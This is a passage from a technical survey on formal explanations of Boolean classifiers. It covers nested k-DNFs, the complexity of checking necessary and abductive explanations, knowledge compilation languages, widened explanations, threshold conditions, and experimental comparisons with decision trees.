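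For k = 3, a tree may need depth 9, which allows up to 512 leaves, while 54 conjunctions are enough to explain every decision of the same classifier. A tree also gives conjunctions for both classes, but it is more restricted because all its paths must begin with the same question.

### Nested k-DNFs

A classifier can have a k-DNF for one class without being interpretable at level k, as the "or" of pairs shows. Cooper and colleagues therefore look for k-DNFs whose form guarantees short explanations for the other class too, and propose a new family, nested k-DNFs.

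To build one, arrange literals in a square grid with k rows and k columns. Each conjunction takes some number of literals from each row, always starting from the left and without skipping any, and at most k literals in total. The formula is an "or" of any number of such conjunctions. For the loan rule, the grid is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a | b |
| Row 2 | c | d |

The permitted conjunctions of two literals are "a and b", "a and c" and "c and d". The loan rule uses "a and b" and "c and d". The conjunction "b and d" is not permitted because it skips the literals a and c.

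The left-to-right rule keeps explanations of refusals short. To guarantee a refusal, at least one literal must fail in every conjunction. If a set of failed literals includes two from the same row, the one on the right is redundant, because every conjunction that uses it also uses the one on the left. A minimal set therefore contains at most one literal from each of the k rows, so at most k features explain any refusal.

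Cooper and colleagues derive this from a broader test. A k-DNF is interpretable at level k if no k + 1 literals can be matched with k + 1 of its conjunctions so that each conjunction contains its own literal and none of the others. An "or" of more than k disjoint pairs fails the test, since each pair can be matched with one of its own literals. Majority passes, although it is not a nested k-DNF when k is 3 or more.

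The family is still broad. It contains every k-DNF with at most k conjunctions, since each conjunction can have a row to itself. It also contains every function of k features, including parity. For three features, the grid that achieves this is

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x1 | not x2 | not x3 |
| Row 2 | x2 | not x3 | not x1 |
| Row 3 | x3 | not x1 | not x2 |

Combining "x1 and not x2" from the first row with "x3" from the third describes the input that has x1 and x3 but not x2. Any other input with at least one feature present can be described the same way. The input with no features present cannot, but unless the function accepts every input, one can relabel the features so that the function rejects this one.

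A nested k-DNF can use at most k² different literals, whereas a tree of depth k can ask about as many as 2^k − 1 features. Despite this, Cooper and colleagues prove that nested k-DNFs can express more functions than trees of depth k when the total number of features n satisfies

k² ≤ n ≤ 2^(2^(k−1)/k − 1).

The smallest k for which any n satisfies both inequalities is 7, where n can be anything from 49 to 282. The result therefore does not show which family is richer for smaller values of k, which are the most attractive for explanation.

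One class can also have a nested k-DNF when the other does not. The loan rule is a nested 2-DNF, but the rule for refusals is not, because it needs four conjunctions of two literals and a grid of two rows has only three. Someone fitting a nested k-DNF to data may therefore want to try each class in turn. Cooper and colleagues did this in their experiments, and the accuracy was broadly comparable to that of decision trees. Bousdira, Cooper and colleagues (2026) have since released software that finds nested k-DNFs by translating the search into a logical satisfiability problem.

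### Counting features is not measuring readers

The definition treats a short explanation as one that a person can easily understand, but Cooper and colleagues report no experiment with readers to support this. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research indicating that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once. If so, k = 5 would be about the limit for explaining one decision.

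At that limit, the formula can still be too long for a person to read in full. The bound of k^k is 27 conjunctions for k = 3, 256 for k = 4 and 3,125 for k = 5. Since the bound is exact, some classifiers give every applicant an explanation of at most five features but have an exact DNF for one class with 15,625 literals. "Small enough k" has to mean about 3 if one person is to read the whole formula, although many classifiers with a given k need far fewer conjunctions than the maximum.

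The value of k also depends on how the data are encoded. The theorem concerns features with two values, and Cooper and colleagues convert other features into that form. For example, Darwiche and Ji divide a flower's petal width at 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7. If the width is one feature with four states, "between 0.6 and 1.5" is a condition on a single feature. If the data instead record whether the width is above 0.6 and whether it is above 1.5, the same condition uses two features, though a reader would probably find it no harder to understand. Koriche and Bounia point out that a count of features can also understate how much a reader has to keep in mind, because k features with c possible values each have c^k combinations.

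## Proofs about computing explanations

A classifier can have short explanations that take a very long time to find or check. Complexity theory measures how much time or memory a problem needs as its input grows. Here the input is a classifier, together with a formula or a decision to explain. The results describe the worst case, so a problem that is hard in this sense may still be quick to solve for many of the classifiers people build.

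### Classes of difficulty

The proofs in this area sort problems into seven classes:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
- **L** contains the problems that need memory for only a fixed number of counters and pointers into the input.
- **NL** allows the same small memory but lets the algorithm guess. A typical problem is whether one-way streets connect two places, since someone who guesses each turn has to remember only the current position.
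- **NP** contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. "Does the bank approve anyone?" is such a question, and the proof is an approved applicant.
- **co-NP** contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. To refute "every approved applicant has a steady income", one approved applicant without a steady income is enough.
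- **D^P** contains questions that combine one from NP with one from co-NP and get a "yes" only if both do.
- **Σ₂^P** contains questions of the form "is there something that works for every input?", such as "is there a formula with ten literals that agrees with the classifier on every input?"

L is contained in NL, which is contained in P. P is contained in both NP and co-NP, which are both contained in D^P, and D^P is contained in Σ₂^P. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers believe that no NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this. In practice, people give such problems to SAT solvers, programs that search for an input satisfying a formula and often succeed on large cases.

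### Testing one literal at a time

Calautti and colleagues ask how hard it is to check that a condition is necessary for a class, and that it is the strongest necessary condition their language can express. Each condition in that language joins equalities and inequalities, called literals, with "and". Without duplicates and literals that are always true or always false, n features give n(n + 1) literals, of which 2n fix one feature and n(n − 1) relate two. Four features give 20 literals and thirty give 930, while the number of possible conjunctions grows exponentially with n.

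The strongest necessary condition is the one that the fewest inputs satisfy. Calautti and colleagues call it minimal, referring to the number of inputs, not the number of literals. They also consider a second criterion, under which a condition is minimal if no other necessary condition holds for only a strict subset of the same inputs. They prove that the two criteria always agree.

The central lemma is that a necessary condition fails to be minimal exactly when some single literal is necessary and does not follow from it. If there is such a literal, adding it to the condition gives a stronger necessary condition. Conversely, suppose a stronger necessary condition exists. Its conjunction with the original is still necessary, and fewer inputs satisfy this conjunction than satisfy the original, so at least one literal of the stronger condition does not follow from the original. That literal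 is necessary because every input in the class satisfies the whole conjunction it comes from.

The lemma leads to a simple algorithm. It starts with the empty condition, repeatedly adds a necessary literal that the condition does not already imply, and stops when there are none left. Suppose a bank lends only to people with a steady income who offer either a guarantor or a deposit but not both, and accepts a deposit only from people without arrears. It approves three of the sixteen possible applicants. The algorithm adds "steady income", which eight applicants satisfy, and then "guarantor ≠ deposit", which leaves four. No other literal is necessary, so it stops. The condition covers the three approved applicants and one rejected applicant, who offers a deposit but has arrears.

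Each literal holds for exactly half of all inputs. Adding a literal to a conjunction halves the number of inputs that satisfy it, unless the literal already follows from the conjunction or contradicts it. The strongest necessary condition for a nonempty class therefore needs at most n literals, however complicated the classifier is. A class containing more than half of the inputs has no informative necessary condition that is a conjunction, because a conjunction with at least one literal holds for at most half of all inputs. The loan rule refuses nine of sixteen applicants, so refusal has no such condition.

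### How the cost depends on the classifier

For a perceptron, which is a linear classifier, the problem of checking a condition is in L. Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a steady income, 3 for no arrears, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for a deposit, and approves anyone with at least 7. To test whether a steady income is necessary, we remove it and grant the other three features. The total is 6, so nobody without a steady income gets the loan. Having no arrears is not necessary, because the other three features total 8 points. To test "guarantor ≠ deposit", we treat the two as a single feature worth 3 points and look for an approved applicant who has both or neither.

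A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. To refute a condition, the algorithm guesses a literal that follows from it and then guesses a path to the class, one node at a time. If the answers along the path do not guarantee the literal, some input in the class violates the literal and therefore the condition. The algorithm stores only the literal and its current position, so the problem is in NL, and Calautti and colleagues prove that it is NL-complete. In a decision tree, only one path leads back from each leaf to the root, so the algorithm does not need to guess and the problem is in L.

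Checking whether a condition is necessary for a class is co-NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks with several layers. The hardness proof converts a logical formula into an equivalent network in polynomial time. The impossible condition "1 = 0" is necessary for the network's positive class exactly when that class is empty, which means that no input satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is co-NP-complete, so the check is co-NP-hard. The condition is a single literal that uses no features, so all the difficulty comes from the network.

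| Classifier | Is the condition necessary? | Is it also the strongest? | Finding the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | in L | in L | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | in L | in L | polynomial time |
| Binary decision diagram | NL-complete | NL-complete | polynomial time |
| Multilayer perceptron | co-NP-complete | D^P-complete | polynomially many calls to a solver |

D^P appears in the table because the second question has two parts. The first is whether the condition is necessary, which is a co-NP question. The second is whether every literal that does not follow from the condition fails to be necessary, and a counterexample for each such literal proves this. A solver can find the strongest condition for a network with thirty features by testing each of the 930 literals once.

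### What the language leaves out

For the loan rule, all twenty literals fail the test, so the algorithm returns the empty condition.

The same happens with the parity of three features. The class contains the three inputs with exactly one feature present and the input with all three. Among these four inputs, any two features take all four combinations of values, so no literal about one or two features holds for the whole class. The inputs with an even number of features present give the same result.

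With two features, the literal "a ≠ b" describes the odd class exactly, whereas a DNF needs "(a and not b) or (not a and b)". Equality literals therefore improve on plain conjunctions, but for parity the gain disappears with three or more features.

### When "or" makes checking harder

If a classifier approves everyone, a DNF is necessary for approval only if it is a tautology, meaning it holds for every possible input. For example, "(a and b) or (not a) or (not b)" is a tautology, although none of its three parts holds for every input. Deciding whether a DNF is a tautology is co-NP-complete, because a DNF is a tautology exactly when no input satisfies its negation, which is a CNF.

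A perceptron whose weights and threshold are all zero approves everyone, and so does a decision tree with a single leaf. Allowing DNFs therefore turns a problem in L into a co-NP-complete one, even for the simplest classifiers. Conjunctions avoid this because a conjunction holds for everyone only if each of its literals does. This supports Calautti and colleagues' remark that disjunction "poses computational challenges", which they do not prove.

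For neural networks, however, allowing "or" does not move this check into a harder class. A single approved input that violates a formula refutes it, whatever connectives the formula uses, so the problem stays in co-NP. Checking whether a condition is the strongest one may even become easier. The strongest necessary DNF always describes the class exactly, so a single input on which a DNF and the network disagree shows that the DNF is not the strongest. This question is therefore in co-NP, while the corresponding question for conjunctions is D^P-complete. But the DNF itself can be very long, with exponentially many conjunctions if the network computes parity.

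### Which connective is cheap depends on the question

An "and" of several conditions is necessary exactly when each condition is, so one can check each condition separately, even if it contains "or". At the bank that awards points, "no arrears or a guarantor" is necessary, because an applicant with neither gets at most 6 points. The same calculation works for a clause of any length. In a decision tree or diagram, one checks that no path to approval allows every literal of the clause to be false. Checking that a CNF is necessary therefore takes polynomial time for all three kinds of classifier.

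For sufficient conditions, the roles are reversed. An "or" of conditions is sufficient exactly when each condition is, so one can check a DNF one conjunction at a time. The CNF is now the hard case. If a classifier refuses everyone, a CNF is sufficient for approval only if no input satisfies it, and checking that is co-NP-complete.

| Question about a perceptron, decision tree or diagram | CNF | DNF |
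|---|---|---|
| Is the formula necessary for the class? | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Is the formula sufficient for the class? | polynomial time only in special cases; co-NP-complete in general | polynomial time |

An exact description has to pass both tests, so checking one is hard in either form.

Disjunctions are the older form for necessary reasons. Calautti and colleagues know of only one earlier work on the same notion, a 2019 paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, whose definitions lead to disjunctions. Under the loan rule, for example, "not a and not c" guarantees refusal, so its negation, "a or c", is necessary for approval.

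The search for the strongest necessary condition also works with such clauses, because it only tests parts and joins them with "and". If the parts are all clauses of one or two literals, four features give 32 of them, compared with 20 equality literals. For the loan rule, the only parts that pass the test are the four clauses of its CNF, so joining them gives the exact rule. This language also contains the original one, since "a = b" means the same as "(a or not b) and (not a or b)". Calautti and colleagues use this translation in one of their proofs. The search is fast because there are few parts and they are joined with "and", and the parts themselves can contain "or".

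### When the classifier is itself a DNF

A DNF can also be the classifier being explained. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) considers nine questions about a classifier, such as which features explain a decision, how many inputs belong to a class, and whether a given conjunction is mandatory for a class. Efficient algorithms answer all nine for decision trees, but all nine are NP-hard for DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network.

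The question about mandatory conjunctions is the one Calautti and colleagues study, restricted to literals that fix one feature. For a DNF, its difficulty depends on the class. A literal is mandatory for approval if it appears in every satisfiable conjunction, which one pass through the formula can check. A refused applicant must fail every conjunction, so a CNF describes the refusals, and it can be hard even to tell whether there are any.

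Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, reach a similar conclusion about decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules that all give the same class, with a default class for inputs that match no rule. They note that such rules look appealingly simple, but that some explanations are harder to compute for them than for decision trees. For example, it is easy to find a small set of features whose change could reverse a tree's decision. For a decision set, any algorithm for this probably has a running time whose exponent grows with the number of changes. Many of their proofs build on the problem of deciding whether a model gives every input the same class, which for a decision set is essentially the tautology problem.

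These results matter less for formulas that a person could read in full. With twenty features, there are about a million possible inputs, and a computer can test them all.

### Finding the shortest formula

Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability via Short Formulas*, study how to find the shortest explanation of a single decision. The classifier is a formula, and the explanation may be any formula built with "and", "or" and "not". To explain a positive decision, a formula must be true of the input, and the classifier must give a positive decision for every input that satisfies the formula. The size of a formula is its number of connectives, negations and occurrences of features. Deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists is Σ₂^P-complete.

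Allowing "or" neither shortens the best explanation of a positive decision nor makes it harder to find. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that for such a decision, some conjunction of the input's own feature values is always among the shortest explanations. This is because any shortest formula can be rewritten as an "or" of conjunctions that each fix every feature the formula mentions. Exactly one of these conjunctions agrees with the input, and it guarantees the class by itself. It mentions each feature only once, so it is no longer than the original formula, provided one gathers its negations by writing "not b and not c" as "not (b or c)".

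The global versions are about equally hard. Jaakkola and colleagues cite a proof that finding the shortest formula equivalent to a given one is Σ₂^P-complete, under a looser notion of completeness that allows repeated calls to a solver. They also cite Umans's proof that deciding whether some conjunction of at most k literals implies a given formula is Σ₂^P-complete.

The form of the classifier matters more. If it is a CNF and the decision is positive, finding a shortest explanation is only NP-complete. Once some features are fixed, it is easy to check whether every clause must hold, so the remaining task is to choose the fewest features that guarantee this. Finding a shortest explanation for a negative decision of a CNF is co-NP-hard. Jaakkola and colleagues also wrote a program for the task and tested it on formulas that describe graphs. It explained positive decisions for graphs of 100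 to 550 vertices, but negative ones only for graphs of 10 to 50. Running times grew roughly exponentially with size in both cases.

An abductive explanation takes less computation to find because it need not be the shortest. An algorithm can go through the input's n features once and drop each one that is not needed to guarantee the prediction. This takes n checks, each of which is fast for a decision tree but a co-NP problem for a neural network.

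### Learning a formula from examples

The computational difficulty changes again when the task is to learn a readable classifier from data. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, discuss the 3-term DNF. Unlike a 3-DNF, it is an "or" of three conjunctions of any length. They cite proofs from 1988 and 1994 that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these classifiers and give its answer as a 3-term DNF, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently (RP = NP).

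The task becomes easy if the answer may be a CNF instead. Multiplying out a 3-term DNF gives a CNF in which each clause contains one literal from each of the three conjunctions. With n features, there are (2n)³ ways to choose the three literals, or 216,000 for thirty features. The learner starts with all these clauses and deletes every one that some positive example violates. This is again the search for the strongest necessary condition, using the positive examples in place of the whole class.

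The resulting formula may contain thousands of clauses, and Dziugaite and colleagues call it "arguably less interpretable" than three conjunctions. It may also take more data to learn, since their bound on the number of examples grows with n³ instead of n. Here, the form that is probably easier to read is harder to compute. The result favours a single conjunction over an "or" of three only when a single conjunction fits the data, because the same deletion method can then learn it quickly.

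### Languages for questions and languages for answers

The formula that specifies which explanation someone wants can be much more complicated than the explanation itself. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, develop languages for such specifications, modelled on database queries. They start from an earlier language, FOIL, whose variables stand for partial inputs, which fix some features and leave the others open. FOIL queries can combine two basic conditions, that a complete input belongs to the positive class and that one partial input extends another, using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is".

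A FOIL query for abductive explanations has to state their definition using several nested conditions, but each answer is a list of feature values, which is a conjunction.

Restricting answers to conjunctions does not keep the computation manageable if the questions are unrestricted. Arenas and colleagues prove that, for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, FOIL contains fixed queries that are hard for that level, even when the classifier is a decision tree. The hierarchy is a series of classes that continues beyond Σ₂^P by alternating "there is" and "for every" more often.

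FOIL is also too weak to express some explanations. No FOIL query defines the smallest abductive explanation, even for decision trees, because a fixed query cannot distinguish two sufficiently long blocks of features whose lengths differ by one. Calautti and colleagues point out that FOIL cannot express necessary reasons, as they define them, because it cannot refer to an individual feature.

The new language, EXPLAINER, can compare partial inputs by how many features they fix, but it limits how queries may nest "for every" and "there is". A fixed query then needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, as long as one can check in polynomial time whether all completions of a partial input get the same class. Decision trees and some kinds of circuit allow this check. Queries in a related language, Opt-FOIL, define the best explanation under a user-defined ordering, such as the explanation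 with the fewest features, and can be answered with polynomially many calls.

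## Languages between a single conjunction and unrestricted disjunction

The formulas in the earlier proofs are exponentially long in one language, where each literal assigns one value to one feature and a formula has at most two layers of "and" and "or". Other languages relax one of these restrictions and allow a limited kind of "or", which makes some of the worst-case formulas short.

### Literals that name several values

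An abductive explanation fixes each of its features at the exact value it has in the input. This is still the usual definition, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adopts it. For numerical features, it can make an explanation very narrow. The explanation might fix a patient's height at 1.825 m when any height between 1.75 m and 1.84 m would lead to the same decision.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace each condition "feature = value" with "feature is in this set". The set must contain the input's own value, the whole conjunction must still guarantee the decision, and no set can be made larger without losing the guarantee. Each literal is then a disjunction over values of one feature, such as "the car is red or blue".

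The algorithm starts from an ordinary abductive explanation and widens one feature at a time. If the feature's values have no order, it tries adding each remaining value in turn and keeps the value only if the conjunction still guarantees the decision. If the feature is a number, the algorithm raises the top of a range in small steps until the guarantee fails, goes back one step, then lowers the bottom of the range in the same way.

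In an example from Marques-Silva, a model's features x1 and x2 can each be 0 or 1, and x3 can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are twelve inputs. The output is ½ whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the output is 0 if x3 is 0 or 2, and more than 2 if x3 is 1. For the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, the abductive explanation is "x1 = 0 and x3 = 0", which covers two inputs.

The algorithm cannot add 1 to the set for x1, because the output could then be ½. For x3, it tries 1, which fails, and then 2, which works. The result, "x1 = 0 and x3 ∈ {0, 2}", covers exactly the four inputs with output 0. (The survey's printed rule gives the output as ½, but its text gives 0.) With one value per literal, an exact description would need two conjunctions joined by "or". If the algorithm treated x3 as a number, it would stop at 1 and add nothing, because {0, 2} is not a range.

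When an explanation allows several values for each feature, the number of combinations it covers multiplies across features. In an example from Izza and colleagues, a rule flags drivers who are young adults or seniors and whose car is red, blue, green or black. Three age groups and six colours give eighteen combinations. For a young adult with a red car, the plain explanation covers only that combination, while the widened one covers 2 × 4 = 8, which are all the combinations the rule flags.

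Marques-Silva notes that widening does not raise the complexity of the task, because each step repeats the check used to find the abductive explanation, though the number of checks grows with the number of values. Izza and colleagues tested random forests of 100 trees on 38 data sets, and the average time for one explanation ranged from 0.02 to 144 seconds across the data sets.

On three of the 38 data sets the algorithm widened nothing, probably because their features have only two values. Allowing both values of such a feature is the same as dropping it, and no feature can be dropped from a minimal explanation. The features in the loan rule and in the classifiers used in the proofs about length also have only two values, so widening can't change those explanations either.

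### Searching for the widest explanation

The result can depend on which feature the algorithm widens first. Suppose a bank gives each applicant an income score and a savings score from 0 to 100, and lends to anyone whose scores add up to at least 100. An applicant has 60 on both. Widening income first gives "income at least 40 and savings at least 60", and widening savings first swaps the two thresholds. Each rule covers 24% of the possible pairs of scores. The algorithm misses "both at least 50", which covers 25%, whichever score it widens first.

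Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, search for the explanation with the largest coverage, which is the share of the input space that satisfies it. One solver finds the largest region around the input that has not yet been ruled out, starting with the whole space. A second solver searches that region for an input with a different class. If it finds one, the first solver rules out every region that contains this counterexample. The first region without a counterexample is the largest valid one. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially.

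They tested the method on 25 decisions from each of twelve numerical data sets. For random forests, average coverage rose from 0.39% to 4.20% on "bupa" and from 11.84% to 24.11% on "banknote", but only from 52.42% to 53.61% on "car". The explanations for bupa had about as many features as before (4.6 instead of 4.7). The lower coverage figures are for explanations that the one-feature-at-a-time method had already widened, so the comparison shows only the benefit of searching for the best widening.

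The search took between 0.14 seconds and about three minutes on average with the faster of two solvers, while the simpler method took less than a second. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report that solver-based explanation methods for tree ensembles often fail to scale as the number and depth of the trees increase.

Even the widest explanation can miss much of a class. The bank with two scores approves half of all possible pairs, but no conjunction of ranges that guarantees approval covers more than a quarter of all pairs. Such a conjunction describes a rectangle, which can't fill the approved region because a rule that lets savings make up for income has a sloping boundary.

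### Conditions that count

A threshold condition holds when at least k of the literals on a list hold. "And" is the special case in which k is the length of the list, and "or" is the case k = 1. The majority function on 11 features can be written as "at least 6 of these 11", whereas a disjunction of conjunctions needs 462 conjunctions of six literals each. The parity of 20 features can be written as a disjunction of ten exact counts, "exactly 1, or exactly 3, ... or exactly 19", instead of 524,288 conjunctions. Each exact count combines two threshold conditions. For example, "exactly 3" means "at least 3" and "not at least 4".

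A single threshold condition is also easy to check. The bank in the earlier example gives 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for four features and approves anyone with at least 7 points. Having at least two of the features is necessary for approval, because no single feature gives more than 5 points. Having at least three is not sufficient, because the three weakest give only 6 points in total.

The same calculation works for any linear classifier. In a decision tree, one counts how many of the listed literals each path makes true or false. Both tests therefore take polynomial time, whereas for DNFs and CNFs one of the two tests is co-NP-complete.

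The difficulty returns when an explanation combines several threshold conditions. Every clause is a threshold condition with k = 1, so a conjunction of threshold conditions can express any CNF formula, and it can be hard to tell whether any input satisfies such a formula.

A single threshold condition cannot express the loan rule, "(a and b) or (c and d)", even if each feature has its own weight. The weights of a and b would have to add up to at least the threshold, and so would those of c and d, so all four would add up to at least twice the threshold. But the weights of a and c would have to add up to less than the threshold, and so would those of b and d, so all four would add up to less than twice the threshold.

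### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram can represent parity compactly because its branches can rejoin. It tests the features in a fixed order, and the only information needed from earlier tests is whether the number of features present so far is odd or even. This takes one node for the first feature and two for each later one, or 2n − 1 nodes for n features. For twenty features, the diagram needs 39 nodes, while a decision tree needs more than a million.

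The diagram for the majority of eleven features counts how many features have been present and how many absent, and stops when either count reaches six. Until then, each count is between 0 and 5, so the diagram has 36 nodes. The diagram for the bank's rule, which requires at least one document from each of ten pairs, needs two nodes per pair.

| Classifier | Conjunctions in the shortest DNF | Description with threshold conditions | Nodes in a decision diagram |
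|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 11 features | 462 | one condition | 36 |
| Parity of 20 features | 524,288 | ten exact counts joined by "or" | 39 |
| Ten pairs of documents | 1,024 | ten conditions joined by "and" | 20 |

Whether a description is exponentially large therefore depends on both the classifier and the vocabulary. All three classifiers need a long DNF, but each has a short description in both of the other languages.

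The order in which a diagram tests features can greatly affect its size. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when x1 = y1, x2 = y2 and so on for ten pairs. A diagram that tests the two features of each pair together needs three nodes per pair, or 30 in total. A diagram that tests all the x features first must distinguish 1,024 combinations of values before it tests the first y. With the equality literals of Calautti and colleagues, a single conjunction of ten literals describes this classifier.

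Diagrams also have worst cases. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* cites a classifier whose n² features record which arrows exist between n points. The classifier accepts networks that contain a certain kind of fully connected group. It has only on the order of n³ prime implicants, so its DNF is fairly short, but any diagram that tests each feature at most once along a path is exponentially large.

### Trading length for easy questions

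Knowledge compilation means translating a formula once, possibly slowly, into a form that makes many questions about it quick to answer. In "A Knowledge Compilation Map", Darwiche and Marquis call a language A at least as succinct as a language B if every formula in B has an equivalent in A that is at most polynomially longer. The equivalent only has to exist, and finding it may take a long time.

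The most general of these languages consists of circuits, which combine literals with "and" and "or" in any number of layers and can reuse parts. Two restrictions make circuits easier to work with. A circuit is decomposable (a DNNF) if the parts of every "and" share no features. A DNNF is also deterministic (a d-DNNF) if no input can satisfy two parts of the same "or".

The loan rule as written is decomposable but not deterministic, because an applicant with all four assets satisfies both halves. This version is both:

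(a and b) or [(not a or (a and not b)) and c and d].

This version has seven literals instead of four, but one can count the approved applicants by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". The first half covers four applicants, since c and d can take any values. The second covers 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, for a total of seven. In the original version, the same calculation would count the applicant with all four assets twice.

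Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, prove that three operations are enough to find an abductive explanation in polynomial time: filling in the values of some features, testing whether the resulting circuit accepts every input, and testing whether it accepts any. With these operations, one can drop unneeded features one at a time. When explaining an approval, one can drop a feature if the circuit still accepts every input that matches the remaining features, and when explaining a refusal, if it still accepts none of them.

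The next table combines this result with the map. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

| Form of the classifier | Does it accept any input? | Does it accept every input? | How many does it accept? | Finding one abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNF or DNNF | quick | hard | hard | quick for refusals, hard for approvals |
| CNF | hard | quick | hard | quick for approvals, hard for refusals |
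| List of all prime implicants | quick | quick | hard | quick |
| d-DNNF | quick | quick | quick | quick |
| Decision diagram with a fixed order of questions | quick | quick | quick | quick |

One can also quickly test whether two ordered diagrams describe the same classifier, while no quick test is known for d-DNNFs. However, some classifiers with a short d-DNNF need an exponentially large ordered diagram. Darwiche and Marquis therefore advise choosing the most succinct language that supports the queries one needs.

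Researchers have since added languages to the map, including two for threshold conditions. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) examines a language that represents a classifier by labelled examples and gives each input the class of the nearest example. Two examples, one with every feature and one with none, are enough to represent the majority function. According to the paper, the language is a poor target for compilation, partly because one cannot fill in feature values in polynomial time. But one can quickly test whether a conjunction guarantees either class, and that test is all an algorithm needs to find an abductive explanation by dropping features one at a time.

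In all these cases the explanation is still a conjunction, and the circuit is only a means of computing it. Darwiche and Marquis say that their most powerful languages are unsuitable for people to interpret directly, though they report no experiment on this. Marques-Silva adds that the limited size of the models that compilation can handle remains a major drawback.

### Dropping redundant alternatives

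Another approach is to keep plain conjunctions but report fewer of them. Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (2023), consider features that depend on one another. In one of their examples, a classifier accepts anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both abductive explanations, but "pregnant" is redundant if only women can be pregnant.

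They define the coverage of an explanation as the set of inputs that satisfy both the explanation and the constraints. They then discard any explanation whose coverage lies strictly inside that of another valid explanation. If several of the remaining minimal explanations cover the same inputs, they keep only one.

Another of their examples shows how large the reduction can be. Suppose a bank records eleven features of each applicant and a twelfth, "passed screening", which is true exactly when at least six of the eleven are present. The bank approves those who passed. An applicant with all the features has 463 abductive explanations, namely "passed screening" and each of the 462 sets of six features. "Passed screening" covers 1,024 of the 2,048 possible applicants, while each set of six covers only 32 of those 1,024, so "passed screening" is the only explanation that remains.

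The reduction comes entirely from the constraint. Cooper and Amgoud prove that without constraints, their minimal explanations are the same as ordinary abductive explanations. So an applicant who submits all twenty documents to the bank with ten pairs still has 1,024 explanations.

Selection by coverage is also harder to compute. Testing whether it keeps a valid explanation is complete for Π₂^P, the class of complements of problems in Σ₂^P. Checking explanations only against a sample of inputs reduces the task to polynomial time, but the explanations can then contradict each other. For example, from a sample with a mouse and an eagle, one might conclude that one animal is a mammal because it feeds its young milk and another is not because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both.

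### Whether richer literals only hide the complexity

"Passed screening" is short because the feature's definition already includes the counting. In the extreme case, a literal that means "the bank approves this applicant" would explain every approval by itself, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. Counting literals is therefore not a fair way to compare languages whose literals differ in complexity.

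A fairer measure is the number of bits needed to specify one formula among all those the language allows. There are fewer than two million threshold conditions on eleven features, so 21 bits are enough to specify one. Each conjunction in a DNF is one of 3^11 possibilities, which takes about 17.4 bits, so listing the 462 conjunctions for majority takes about 8,000 bits. Most of the saving remains under this measure.

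The rule about drivers saves less. A single conjunction of a set of ages and a set of colours takes about 8.5 bits, compared with 33 for eight separate combinations. The description is about four times shorter, although the number of conjunctions falls from eight to one. If a literal uses a term the reader doesn't know, the bits for its definition count too.

No vocabulary can give most classifiers short descriptions, because the counting argument about DNFs applies to every language. Fewer than 2^(2^n − 10) descriptions are shorter than 2^n − 10 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than its full table of decisions. A richer vocabulary therefore helps only if it suits the classifiers that people build.

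Bits are harder to count when a literal has no written definition. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains image classifiers in terms of concepts and tests a concept's role with algorithms that erase it. The coverage of the explanations varied with the combination of erasure algorithm and search method. A literal that names a concept may be a single word, but its guarantee depends partly on the erasure algorithm.

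## Measurements on data sets

The proofs don't establish how long an "or" of conjunctions has to be for the classifiers that people train. Researchers have measured this on dozens of data sets, mostly by learning a formula directly from recorded cases. The formula is then the classifier, and they measure how often it gets the recorded answers right. A few researchers instead start from a neural network and look for a formula that gives the same answers. This is closer to what the field means by an explanation, because such a formula can be wrong about the network.

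### Nested k-DNFs and decision trees

Cooper and colleagues wrote a simple program that learns nested k-DNFs. It first fills the grid of literals row by row, choosing each literal so that the row so far holds for many examples of the class and few other examples. It then goes through the conjunctions that the grid permits, starting with the longest. It keeps a conjunction if most of the examples it newly covers belong to the class, or if it covers some examples of the class and no others. Finally, it removes redundant conjunctions.

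Given all sixteen decisions of the loan rule, the program found "(a and b) or (c and d)". CART, a standard program for growing decision trees, needed a tree of depth 4.

The main experiment used 11 data sets with 122 to 6,167 examples and 11 to 68 two-valued features. For each k from 2 to 6, Cooper and colleagues compared nested k-DNFs with CART trees of depth at most k. They also learned a second DNF for the opposite class. The table shows results for six of the data sets at k = 6.

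| Data set | Tree accuracy | DNF accuracy (class / opposite class) | Leaves in the tree | Conjunctions in the DNF for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 67.0% | 66.5% / 67.7% | 51.4 | 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 77.4% | 79.6% / 77.0% | 43.4 | 5.8 |
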